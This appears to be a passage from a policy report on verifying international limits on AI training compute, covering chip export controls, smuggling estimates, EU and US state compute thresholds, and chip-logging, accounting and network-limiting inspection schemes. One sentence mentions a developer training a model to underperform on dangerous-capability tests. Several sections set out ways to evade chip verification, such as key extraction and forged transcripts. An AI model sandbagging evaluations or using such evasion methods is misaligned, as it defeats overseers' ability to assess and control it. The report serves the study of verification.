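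Operators cannot evade the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings, because the rule adds up the compute in linked data centres. A company that rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators would seem to stay below the limit, unless regulators decide that training one model across their sites counts as linking them.

The rule also makes data centres find out who their customers are. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that if a data centre refuses to say who owns its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the recipient is American, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China.

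All of this still depends on control over the hardware. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House of Representatives has passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the Commerce Department license remote access to the hardware.

### How many chips get through

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* also reports that Nvidia's B300, from the Blackwell generation that the United States has never licensed for China, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

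Researchers can't work out the total from cases like these, so they estimate it. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cites a figure of 276,000 chips for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, another US think tank. That is 4 percent of what American chipmakers planned to produce, a share that is assumed rather than measured.

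Trade statistics offer firmer evidence, at least for one route. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap, since smugglers have to hide the destination from Malaysian customs but have less to fear from Chinese customs. Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods travel through a third country.

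The widest estimate comes from Epoch AI, the research institute where Juniewicz published this analysis. *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a blog post, gives Epoch's range as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, potentially a third of all the compute in China. The upper end is more than five times the lower end. The estimate is a running total in H100-equivalents, so it does not contradict the lower count of chips for 2024 alone.

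Estimates of China's total compute are no more exact. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague independently reached nearly the same number by estimating how much compute Chinese models need. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude, and names smuggling and remote access as the main unknowns.

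Rented capacity may be larger than the smuggled stock. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, reports an estimate of about a million rented H100-equivalents in 2026 and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Half of ChinaTalk's total is 1.4 million, and subtracting the million rented would leave about 400,000 smuggled chips, near the bottom of Epoch's range. The comparison is rough because these sources use different dates and definitions.

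Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, may have used both routes. Grunewald writes that it spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers, which it rented to Chinese firms such as Alibaba. US authorities also suspect it of smuggling some into China.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification would let a regulator check where a chip is without visiting it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay also sets a limit on the distance:

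maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is licensed for Singapore, and a server there sends it a message and receives a signed reply 4 milliseconds later. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the signal has covered at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, and the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13.3 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. The real distance is shorter than 600 kilometres, because light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of its full speed and the chip needs time to sign the reply.

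A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply may only mean that the network was busy. If a reply takes 20 milliseconds, for example, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, far enough to be in Hainan. Regulators would need servers close to the data centres, and the method is least useful near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a reply from a chip there would have to arrive in under a millisecond to rule China out.

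The method is only as secure as the key, which is stored inside a chip that the smuggler owns and can take apart. A smuggler who extracts the key can put it in a small device in Singapore that signs every challenge while the chip works in China. Forwarding the challenges to China instead would not work, because the server would detect the extra delay. An intelligence agency is much better equipped to extract the key than a dishonest reseller, and a treaty would have to guard against intelligence agencies. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The regulator would then know that something might be wrong, but not where the chip had gone.

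The US Congress may soon require this or something similar. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee version from March 2026 that gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the mechanism, such as location signals or periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an operator who knows the date can move chips beforehand. This is a sound objection, since sampling works only if the chips stay where they are.

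In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

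On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 1.4 percent of the 6.9 million AI chips that American companies planned to make in 2026, based on the Institute for Progress figures. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software can cryptographically confirm a chip's authenticity only in the two newest generations, and Nvidia has not said when the requirement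 will apply or how audits will verify location.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would extend restrictions on chipmaking equipment to suppliers in allied countries. None of the three is law yet. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, but in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from it.

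### What a treaty could use

The controls show that governments can only partly track new chips. Smuggled chips matter for a treaty because they shorten breakout time. Suppose all the smuggled chips in Epoch's estimate worked as one cluster, as efficiently as the cluster in the earlier example. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100 days with 290,000 H100-equivalents and 18 days with 1.6 million. If monitors and governments needed 35 days to detect a run and respond, they would be in time in the first case and 17 days late in the second. Smuggled chips are actually scattered among many owners, which would slow a violator down. But treaty designers would not know which case they faced and would have to assume something close to the worse one.

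Some chips leak into China because it has not agreed to the limits and has no reason to stop them. Its customs officers even record some of the shipments that Malaysia's exporters appear to conceal. A treaty would require China to report and stop such imports, which should make private smuggling much harder. A government that wanted to cheat could still smuggle chips itself and falsify the records.

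A treaty would also have to count chips that export controls don't cover. The United States tracks exports, but a Chinese government that accepted a cap would want to know how many chips American companies hold at home. Export licensing has given the US government no practice in sharing that information with a rival.

Over time the controls may also make chips harder to count by pushing China to produce its own. When Chinese companies cannot rely on Nvidia, they have more reason to buy from Huawei, and Beijing has more reason to pay for new factories. Once China makes enough advanced chips itself, records in Taiwan will no longer cover its supply, and monitors will need access to factories on the mainland. The shift has not gone very far. According to Expansión, only two of the 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. China also wanted its own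 chip industry long before 2022, so the controls are not the only cause. Limits on chipmaking equipment counteract the shift by making it harder for Chinese factories to meet the extra demand.

Supporters can argue that the controls make a treaty easier by reducing the number of parties that matter. If advanced chips go only to the United States, its allies and buyers Washington has checked, few other countries can assemble a large cluster, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the danger. Scharre and Lamberth's criteria support part of this argument, since a limit is more feasible when fewer states must consent. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, much as the other parties to the Iran deal lifted sanctions.

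The argument is convincing about the number of parties but less so about their willingness to accept a cap. The Institute for Progress calculates that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. A government that expects such a lead has less reason to accept a cap on itself, and China would see a cap as making its disadvantage permanent. Beijing threatened countermeasures over the latest rule days before the two presidents met in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

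An offer to relax the controls would also have to be believable. The United States opened H200 sales to China in January 2026, but by December Congress was preparing a law to block sales of the next generation of chips. Chinese negotiators would want some protection against another reversal, which Iran lacked when the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal. The United States would need protection too, because chips already sold would stay in China if the agreement collapsed.

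## Training-compute thresholds in EU and US state law

Unlike export controls, which apply to chips, three laws on AI developers apply based on the total compute used to train a model. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26. Companies may exceed these thresholds, but they must then assess risks, report accidents and publish documents. Several draft treaties would instead prohibit training above a similar figure. Still, these laws are a first test of how governments apply rules based on training compute.

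### Who reports and who can check

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, the Act's term for harm that could spread widely through the EU, for instance to public health or security.

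The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market, does the reporting. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), providers should estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, since they have to allocate chips in advance anyway. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission of the figure and how they arrived at it. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and planned safeguards do not count. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the provider.

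The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In late August it asked more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures. In October the news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the answers and that the requests did not imply any violation.

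The EU can question Chinese developers without Beijing's consent because the AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model on the EU market. But the Act exempts models that governments use only for military purposes. It is less clear whether it covers models that a company does not release, although Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may.

California's law is clearer about what happens inside a company. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations. If the developer's annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure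 more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

New York requires the same frameworks and public reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) also bars large developers from developing or operating such models in the state without first filing a disclosure statement.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
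|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, penalties since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Compute figure goes to | The Commission | Nobody | Nobody |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
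| Who can act | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand information and test models | The attorney general, who can sue | The attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Neither California nor New York requires developers to report total training compute. A developer in California decides for itself whether it is over the compute threshold, and its public report must give the model's release date and languages but not its compute. New York's disclosure statement identifies the company, its owners and its contact persons. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state's new office has the power to write rules, so it could require more. In May 2026,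 a New York State Senate bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), proposed that third parties verify compliance.

The penalties also differ. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover would risk up to $600 million in the EU. In California it would risk $1 million per violation, which is 26 minutes of its turnover. Under the deterrence condition in the first section, a $1 million penalty outweighs a gain of no more than $19 million, even with a 95 percent chance of detection. In California, developers below the revenue line must still publish reports on their models, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

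### Estimating a training run

The Commission's guidelines give a formula for providers that know how much hardware they used:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak rate × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run actually reaches. One of the guidelines' examples is a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. Each chip has a peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and the Commission assumes a utilisation of 50 percent. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the total is

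370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

which is about one-fifteenth of the EU line. On the same assumptions, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes 5.6 million chip-hours, and reaching 10^26 takes 56 million.

A provider can also estimate training compute from the model's size and training data. For many language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Austria's regulator arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

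The guidelines accept an error of up to 30 percent of the reported estimate. A provider whose true total is 1.2 × 10^25 could therefore report 9.3 × 10^24 in good faith and stay below the threshold. This does little harm when the figure only triggers paperwork, but under a treaty ceiling it would allow the marginal violations that Baker wanted verification to reveal, unless inspectors could check the figure against chip records.

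Treaty negotiators would also have to agree on how to count operations. The Commission counts every operation equally, whereas the US export rule on rented chips gives more weight to operations on longer numbers. At its peak rate, an H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the same chip-hours can give two different totals.

The Commission also specifies which work counts as part of the training run. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic training data and keeps ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. It excludes compute used for failed experiments, safety tests and research that only added to the staff's knowledge.

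### Why legislators chose compute

Most of the legal discussion goes back to Heim and Koessler (2024), who argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability, developers can quantify it, and outsiders can in principle verify it. A company also knows roughly how much compute a months-long training run will use before the run begins, while tests for dangerous capabilities have to wait until there is a model to test.

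A compute threshold also exempts small developers, because large training runs are expensive. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million and 10^26 about $112 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's original bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. At $2 an hour, the two tests nearly coincide, so dropping the cost test changed little at first. As chips get cheaper, though, companies that spend much less will be able to reach 10^26 operations.

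Something similar has already happened with the EU's lower threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that 10^25 FLOP was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) predicted that tens of models would pass it within months.

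### Where compute and danger come apart

Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and later evidence has made it look weaker. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released about half a year earlier. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, since OpenAI could later apply the same methods to larger models. The finding shows that ranking models by compute can place a weaker model above a stronger one from the same company, but it does not show that compute has stopped being useful.

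Post-training counts towards all three legal thresholds, and SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. But some models stay below the thresholds. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures put its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. The company built its R1 model on V3, and in January 2025 R1 came close to OpenAI's best released model on mathematics and coding tests.

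Developers can also transfer capability through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The Commission does not count the compute that trained the larger model, so if a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model and another 5 × 10^24 to distill it, the smaller model is below the EU threshold. An earlier version of New York's bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, but the final law has no such clause.

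Another gap arises when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the second company could add almost 2 × 10^25, nearly twice the EU threshold, without taking on any of these duties.

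None of the three laws counts the compute a model uses for longer reasoning after release, so a developer could shift compute from training to use and get a more capable system with the same reported total.

### How fast a threshold decays

Better algorithms wear a threshold down even if nobody tries to avoid it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r every year, then after t years

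compute needed = compute needed today ÷ r^t

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, with the same H100s, utilisation and rental price as before.

| | Today | In three years, if needs fall threefold a year | In three years, if needs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10^26 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| H100-hours | 56 million | 2.1 million | 260,000 |
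| Cost at $2 an hour | $112 million | $4.2 million | $0.5 million |

The training compute needed for the capability drops below the EU's threshold after about 25 months in the slower case and about 15 in the faster one. By the third year of the faster case, 750 H100s could do the whole training run in two weeks. That is roughly the most that the new US export rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Inspectors would by then have to look for clusters of a few hundred chips instead of tens of thousands.

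Published estimates of r vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The paper measured performance by how well models predict text. Researchers who use scores on benchmarks (standard tests of skill) tend to get higher figures, and the sixfold rate is at that end of the range. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training and better data, which may improve text prediction only a little but make models much more useful.

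The estimates also depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual improvements in small models. Together with other improvements from the literature, these explained a gain in efficiency of less than a hundredfold between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues' results imply a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from a few changes that help large runs far more than small ones, above all a new model design called the transformer.

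If this is right, the table is too pessimistic about small clusters, because it applies the same rate to clusters of every size. A violator with a few hundred chips would gain less from new algorithms than a company with 100,000. Distillation has the opposite effect, since it lets a small developer benefit from someone else's large run. Treaty designers who don't know which effect is stronger would have to plan for the faster decline.

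The EU and the two states can largely ignore this problem because they want to single out the most advanced models of the day. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best existing models, and the Commission says this is not a fixed level. A threshold with this purpose has to rise as developers train larger models. A treaty against a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, would need a threshold that falls, because it takes less and less compute to produce the same danger. Legislators who update a national threshold may therefore move it in the opposite direction from the one a treaty needs.

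### Repairs and what they cost

Regularly revising the thresholds is the simplest fix, and the laws provide for it. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Revision has been slow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note that the news service MLex had seen, listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments were urging an update in April, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still the same in July.

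California's Department of Technology must deliver its first annual recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, a problem that treaty inspectors would also face. Raising a threshold is much easier for monitors than lowering it, because a higher threshold leaves fewer and larger sites to watch. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP would bring in universities and medium-sized companies, along with many data centres that no inspector has visited.

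Capability triggers track danger more directly than compute thresholds do. Under the AI Act, the Commission can already classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. This could catch an efficient model like DeepSeek's. However, the Commission has to know that the model exists and be able to test it, and by then the developer has finished training. A developer can also evade the trigger by training the model to do badly on the dangerous parts of the test. In a treaty between rival states, inspectors would need access to each country's most secret model, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

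A third approach applies the threshold to the company. California's $500 million revenue threshold partly does this. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating mainly the developer rather than the individual model, with a trigger such as the developer's spending on AI research. Such a rule would cover everything a large developer does, including distilled models and experiments that never become products. Tax authorities and auditors already check company accounts, so revenue and spending are easy to observe in the open economy. The approach fails for a military laboratory, which has no revenue and can hide its budget. A private laboratory that spends billions of investors' money but sells nothing would not count as large under California's rule either.

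A compute threshold passes the relevance test for a treaty when it is used to choose which developers to examine, because the largest developers are still the most likely to reach a new dangerous capability first. GPT-5 may have used less compute than GPT-4.5, but its developer had, by public estimates, already crossed the EU threshold with earlier models. Inspectors who followed the threshold would therefore have been examining the right company, though they would still have had to test the model to learn what it could do.

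The durability test is harder for a compute threshold to pass, because the training compute needed for a given capability falls over time. If it falls three- to sixfold a year, a capability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP will need a tenth of that after 15 to 25 months, and developers the threshold never covered may then be able to reproduce it. Governments could use that time to test the first models and decide what to limit next. But a treaty that treated everything below 10^26 FLOP as safe would permit the same capability within about two years.

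## Verifying a declared training run from chip records

The EU and US state thresholds depend on figures that companies calculate themselves. The United States and China would be unlikely to trust each other's figures, and an inspector couldn't get better ones by visiting a data centre, because forbidden and permitted training runs use the same machines. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips keep records of their work for inspectors to check afterwards. Later proposals build on his scheme.

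### Snapshots, transcripts and re-runs

A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so developers divide its weights among many. During training each chip holds millions or billions of these numbers, which change with every step. In Shavit's scheme the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, takes a snapshot of the chip's weights at random moments, so that the owner can't know when to replace them beforehand. The owner stores the snapshot, and the chip keeps a hash of it, a short fingerprint computed from the data. Nobody can find other data with the same fingerprint, so inspectors would notice if the owner altered the snapshot later.

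The developer also keeps a transcript of every run, because a snapshot alone is only a fragment of an unknown model. The transcript contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Repeating a run with the same data and settings produces nearly the same weights, so any snapshot from the run should closely match the corresponding weights reproduced from an honest transcript.

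Inspectors then pick chips at random from a register. They visit the chips or have them brought to a neutral site, then check the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for tampering. Shavit accepts that a state with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, but he expects most such attacks to leave physical damage.

Finally, the inspectors test the transcript. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so they repeat short stretches of it. They start from one checkpoint, train on the recorded data, and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. An exact match is unlikely because hardware introduces small variations. The tests run on a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. Inspectors learn whether the transcript is correct and whether the run followed the rules, for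 example on total compute or the kind of data used, but they never see the data or the weights.

The compute needed for verification depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. If checkpoints divide a run into 1,000 stretches and 5 percent of the stretches are false, re-running 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one false stretch and takes 6 percent of the original compute. With 10,000 stretches, the same test takes only 0.6 percent, but the developer has to store ten times as many checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than a 20 percent one.

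The transcript test is the least secure part of the scheme. A developer might report one long run as several short ones, but inspectors can prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights produced by a known random-number generator. A determined state might spend more on forging a transcript than the run itself cost, and Shavit left open how to rule this out. Inspectors could partly address it by making developers commit to their training data before they start, when they can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. That doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run. The shift towards post-training has widened this gap since 2023.

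### How many chips to check

Let f be the share of registered chips that took part in a forbidden run. A check on one randomly chosen chip misses the run with probability 1 − f. If the checks are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one chip from the run is

1 − (1 − f)^n

The earlier example of 300 checks on a chip registry used the same formula. With f = 1 percent, the chance that every check misses is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so inspectors find at least one violation about 95 percent of the time.

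| Share of chips in the run | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The total number of chips matters only because the formula depends on the share a run uses, and a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock. The earlier example run of 10^25 FLOP, on 10,000 H100s, would use about 0.36 percent of China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors would need about 840 checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

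Shavit's formula is longer because inspectors can detect a run from a chip only if the chip logged a snapshot during that run. He assumes that each chip logs one every ten days on average. After 30 days, about 95 percent of the chips have logged at least one, so the correction is small, but after ten days only 63 percent have. If inspectors made 300 checks on the tenth day of a run that used 1 percent of the chips, their chance of detecting it would be 85 percent, rather than the 95 percent given by the shorter formula. If the run lasted 29 days, detecting it on the tenth would leave governments 19 days to respond, one fewer than they needed in the first section's example.

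An early snapshot is also weaker evidence of a breach, because it might come from a run that the developer meant to stop below the limit. This is why Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. Inspectors can compensate by setting their detection threshold at half the legal limit. A treaty could also require developers to declare every large run in advance, so that any undeclared large run would be a breach from its first day.

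The staff required would be modest at first but would grow as algorithms improve. Shavit imagines a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimates that finding any run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, with 90 percent probability, would take about 232,000 checks a year. That is 232 inspectors if each handles 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Detection 30 days after a run ends is late, though, since the developer may have copied the model by then. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous capability threefold a year, the target run is 27 times smaller after three years, and inspectors have to make 27 times as many checks. That would take about 6,300 inspectors even if the world's stock of chips stopped growing.

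These figures depend, above all, on the register listing every chip and every log being genuine. No sample of registered chips, however large, will include the chips used in an unregistered run. Sampling a registered chip with a false log doesn't help either, unless inspectors notice the tampering. The figures also depend on inspectors choosing the chips themselves and owners being unable to swap chips before a visit.

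The formula treats each check as an independent chance of success, which is wrong if the transcript is forged. One good forgery would explain the snapshots on every chip in the run, so checking 3,000 chips would be no better than checking 300.

At first, the scheme would not cover all registered chips. Owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell which chips are training a model. Until someone finds one, he writes, some chips must be exempt from logging, and inspectors can check only the rest.

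### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors can also check whether a data centre had enough spare capacity for a forbidden run, a method called compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did, and inspectors verify as many of the declared jobs as they can. The operator passes if too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

A site with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 5.6 million chip-hours at half of peak speed, so inspectors must account for 92 percent of the site's chip-hours to rule one out. They must account for a much larger share if a violator can spread one run over many sites. China's estimated stock of chips provides about two billion chip-hours in 30 days, and the same run would use less than 0.3 percent of them. An error of 1 percent in the national count of chip-hours could hide three runs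 of 10^25 FLOP, though not a single run of 10^26.

It is not yet realistic to account for a training run exactly from chip records. In a study written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. The chips may have performed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a run declared at 10^25, and a violator could pass off hidden work as repetition. An operator could also claim that its chips ran less efficiently than they did. To detect this, inspectors would need a good independent estimate of how much work each job should take.

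Re-running parts of declared jobs would make the accounts more reliable, but inspectors would again need a trusted cluster. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order" because the code and weights loaded onto it may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. Both sides would also have to believe the cluster's chips contain no hidden flaws.

The technology for re-running has improved since 2023, at least for inference, the use of a trained model. According to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a model's output can already be reproduced bit for bit by using the same hardware and software settings. They add that in April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that does this in a large commercial model, supposedly with little loss of speed.

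### Limiting the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart's most practical proposal is to divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips. Links within a pod stay fast, while links between pods are too slow for large-scale training but fast enough for answering users' questions in text. The proposal therefore doesn't require inspecting the chips' work.

This works because training and inference send very different amounts of data. When many pods train one model together, each works on different data and then shares its corrections, called gradients, with the others. A full set of gradients has one number for every weight, so for a model with 405 billion weights, at two bytes per number, it takes up 810 gigabytes. A pod that serves users needs to send only text, which comes to about one megabyte a second if each of its 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token. At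 that speed, one set of gradients would take nine days to leave the pod. A 29-day run would have time for three exchanges, but large runs need thousands or millions of updates, according to Shavit.

A single pod could still train a model alone, but much more slowly. The example run on 10,000 chips would take about six years on a pod's 128, or 78 times as long, which is close to the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want a verification system to impose. This protection weakens as algorithms improve. In the fastest case in the previous section, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need 4.6 × 10^23 in three years, and one pod could do that much computation in about three and a half months.

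Applying the limits requires suitable network equipment, inspections and cameras, but no new chips, and inspectors don't have to read any code. The main technical threat is distributed training, as developers find ways to train across distant sites with less communication. A method that exchanged a thousandth of the data would cut the nine days in the example to 13 minutes. Slow links would also hamper legitimate services that produce images or video, so companies would want exceptions, and each exception would weaken the limit.

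### Recording what enters and leaves

In a design that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Cankaya and colleagues would let data flow freely but record all of it. A device on every cable between a cluster and the outside world computes a hash of everything that passes and sends the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator stores the data. Inspectors can later pick any hash and demand the matching data, which the operator must reproduce by repeating the computation in a secure facility. By the same sampling formula as before, if the operator has misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random demands expose the misreporting about 96 percent of the time.

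The device is unusual because neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters divide the light in the fibre-optic cables, so each side can watch the signals and confirm that the other's equipment behaves correctly. The operator can see that only hashes reach the inspectors. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can hide a message in them.

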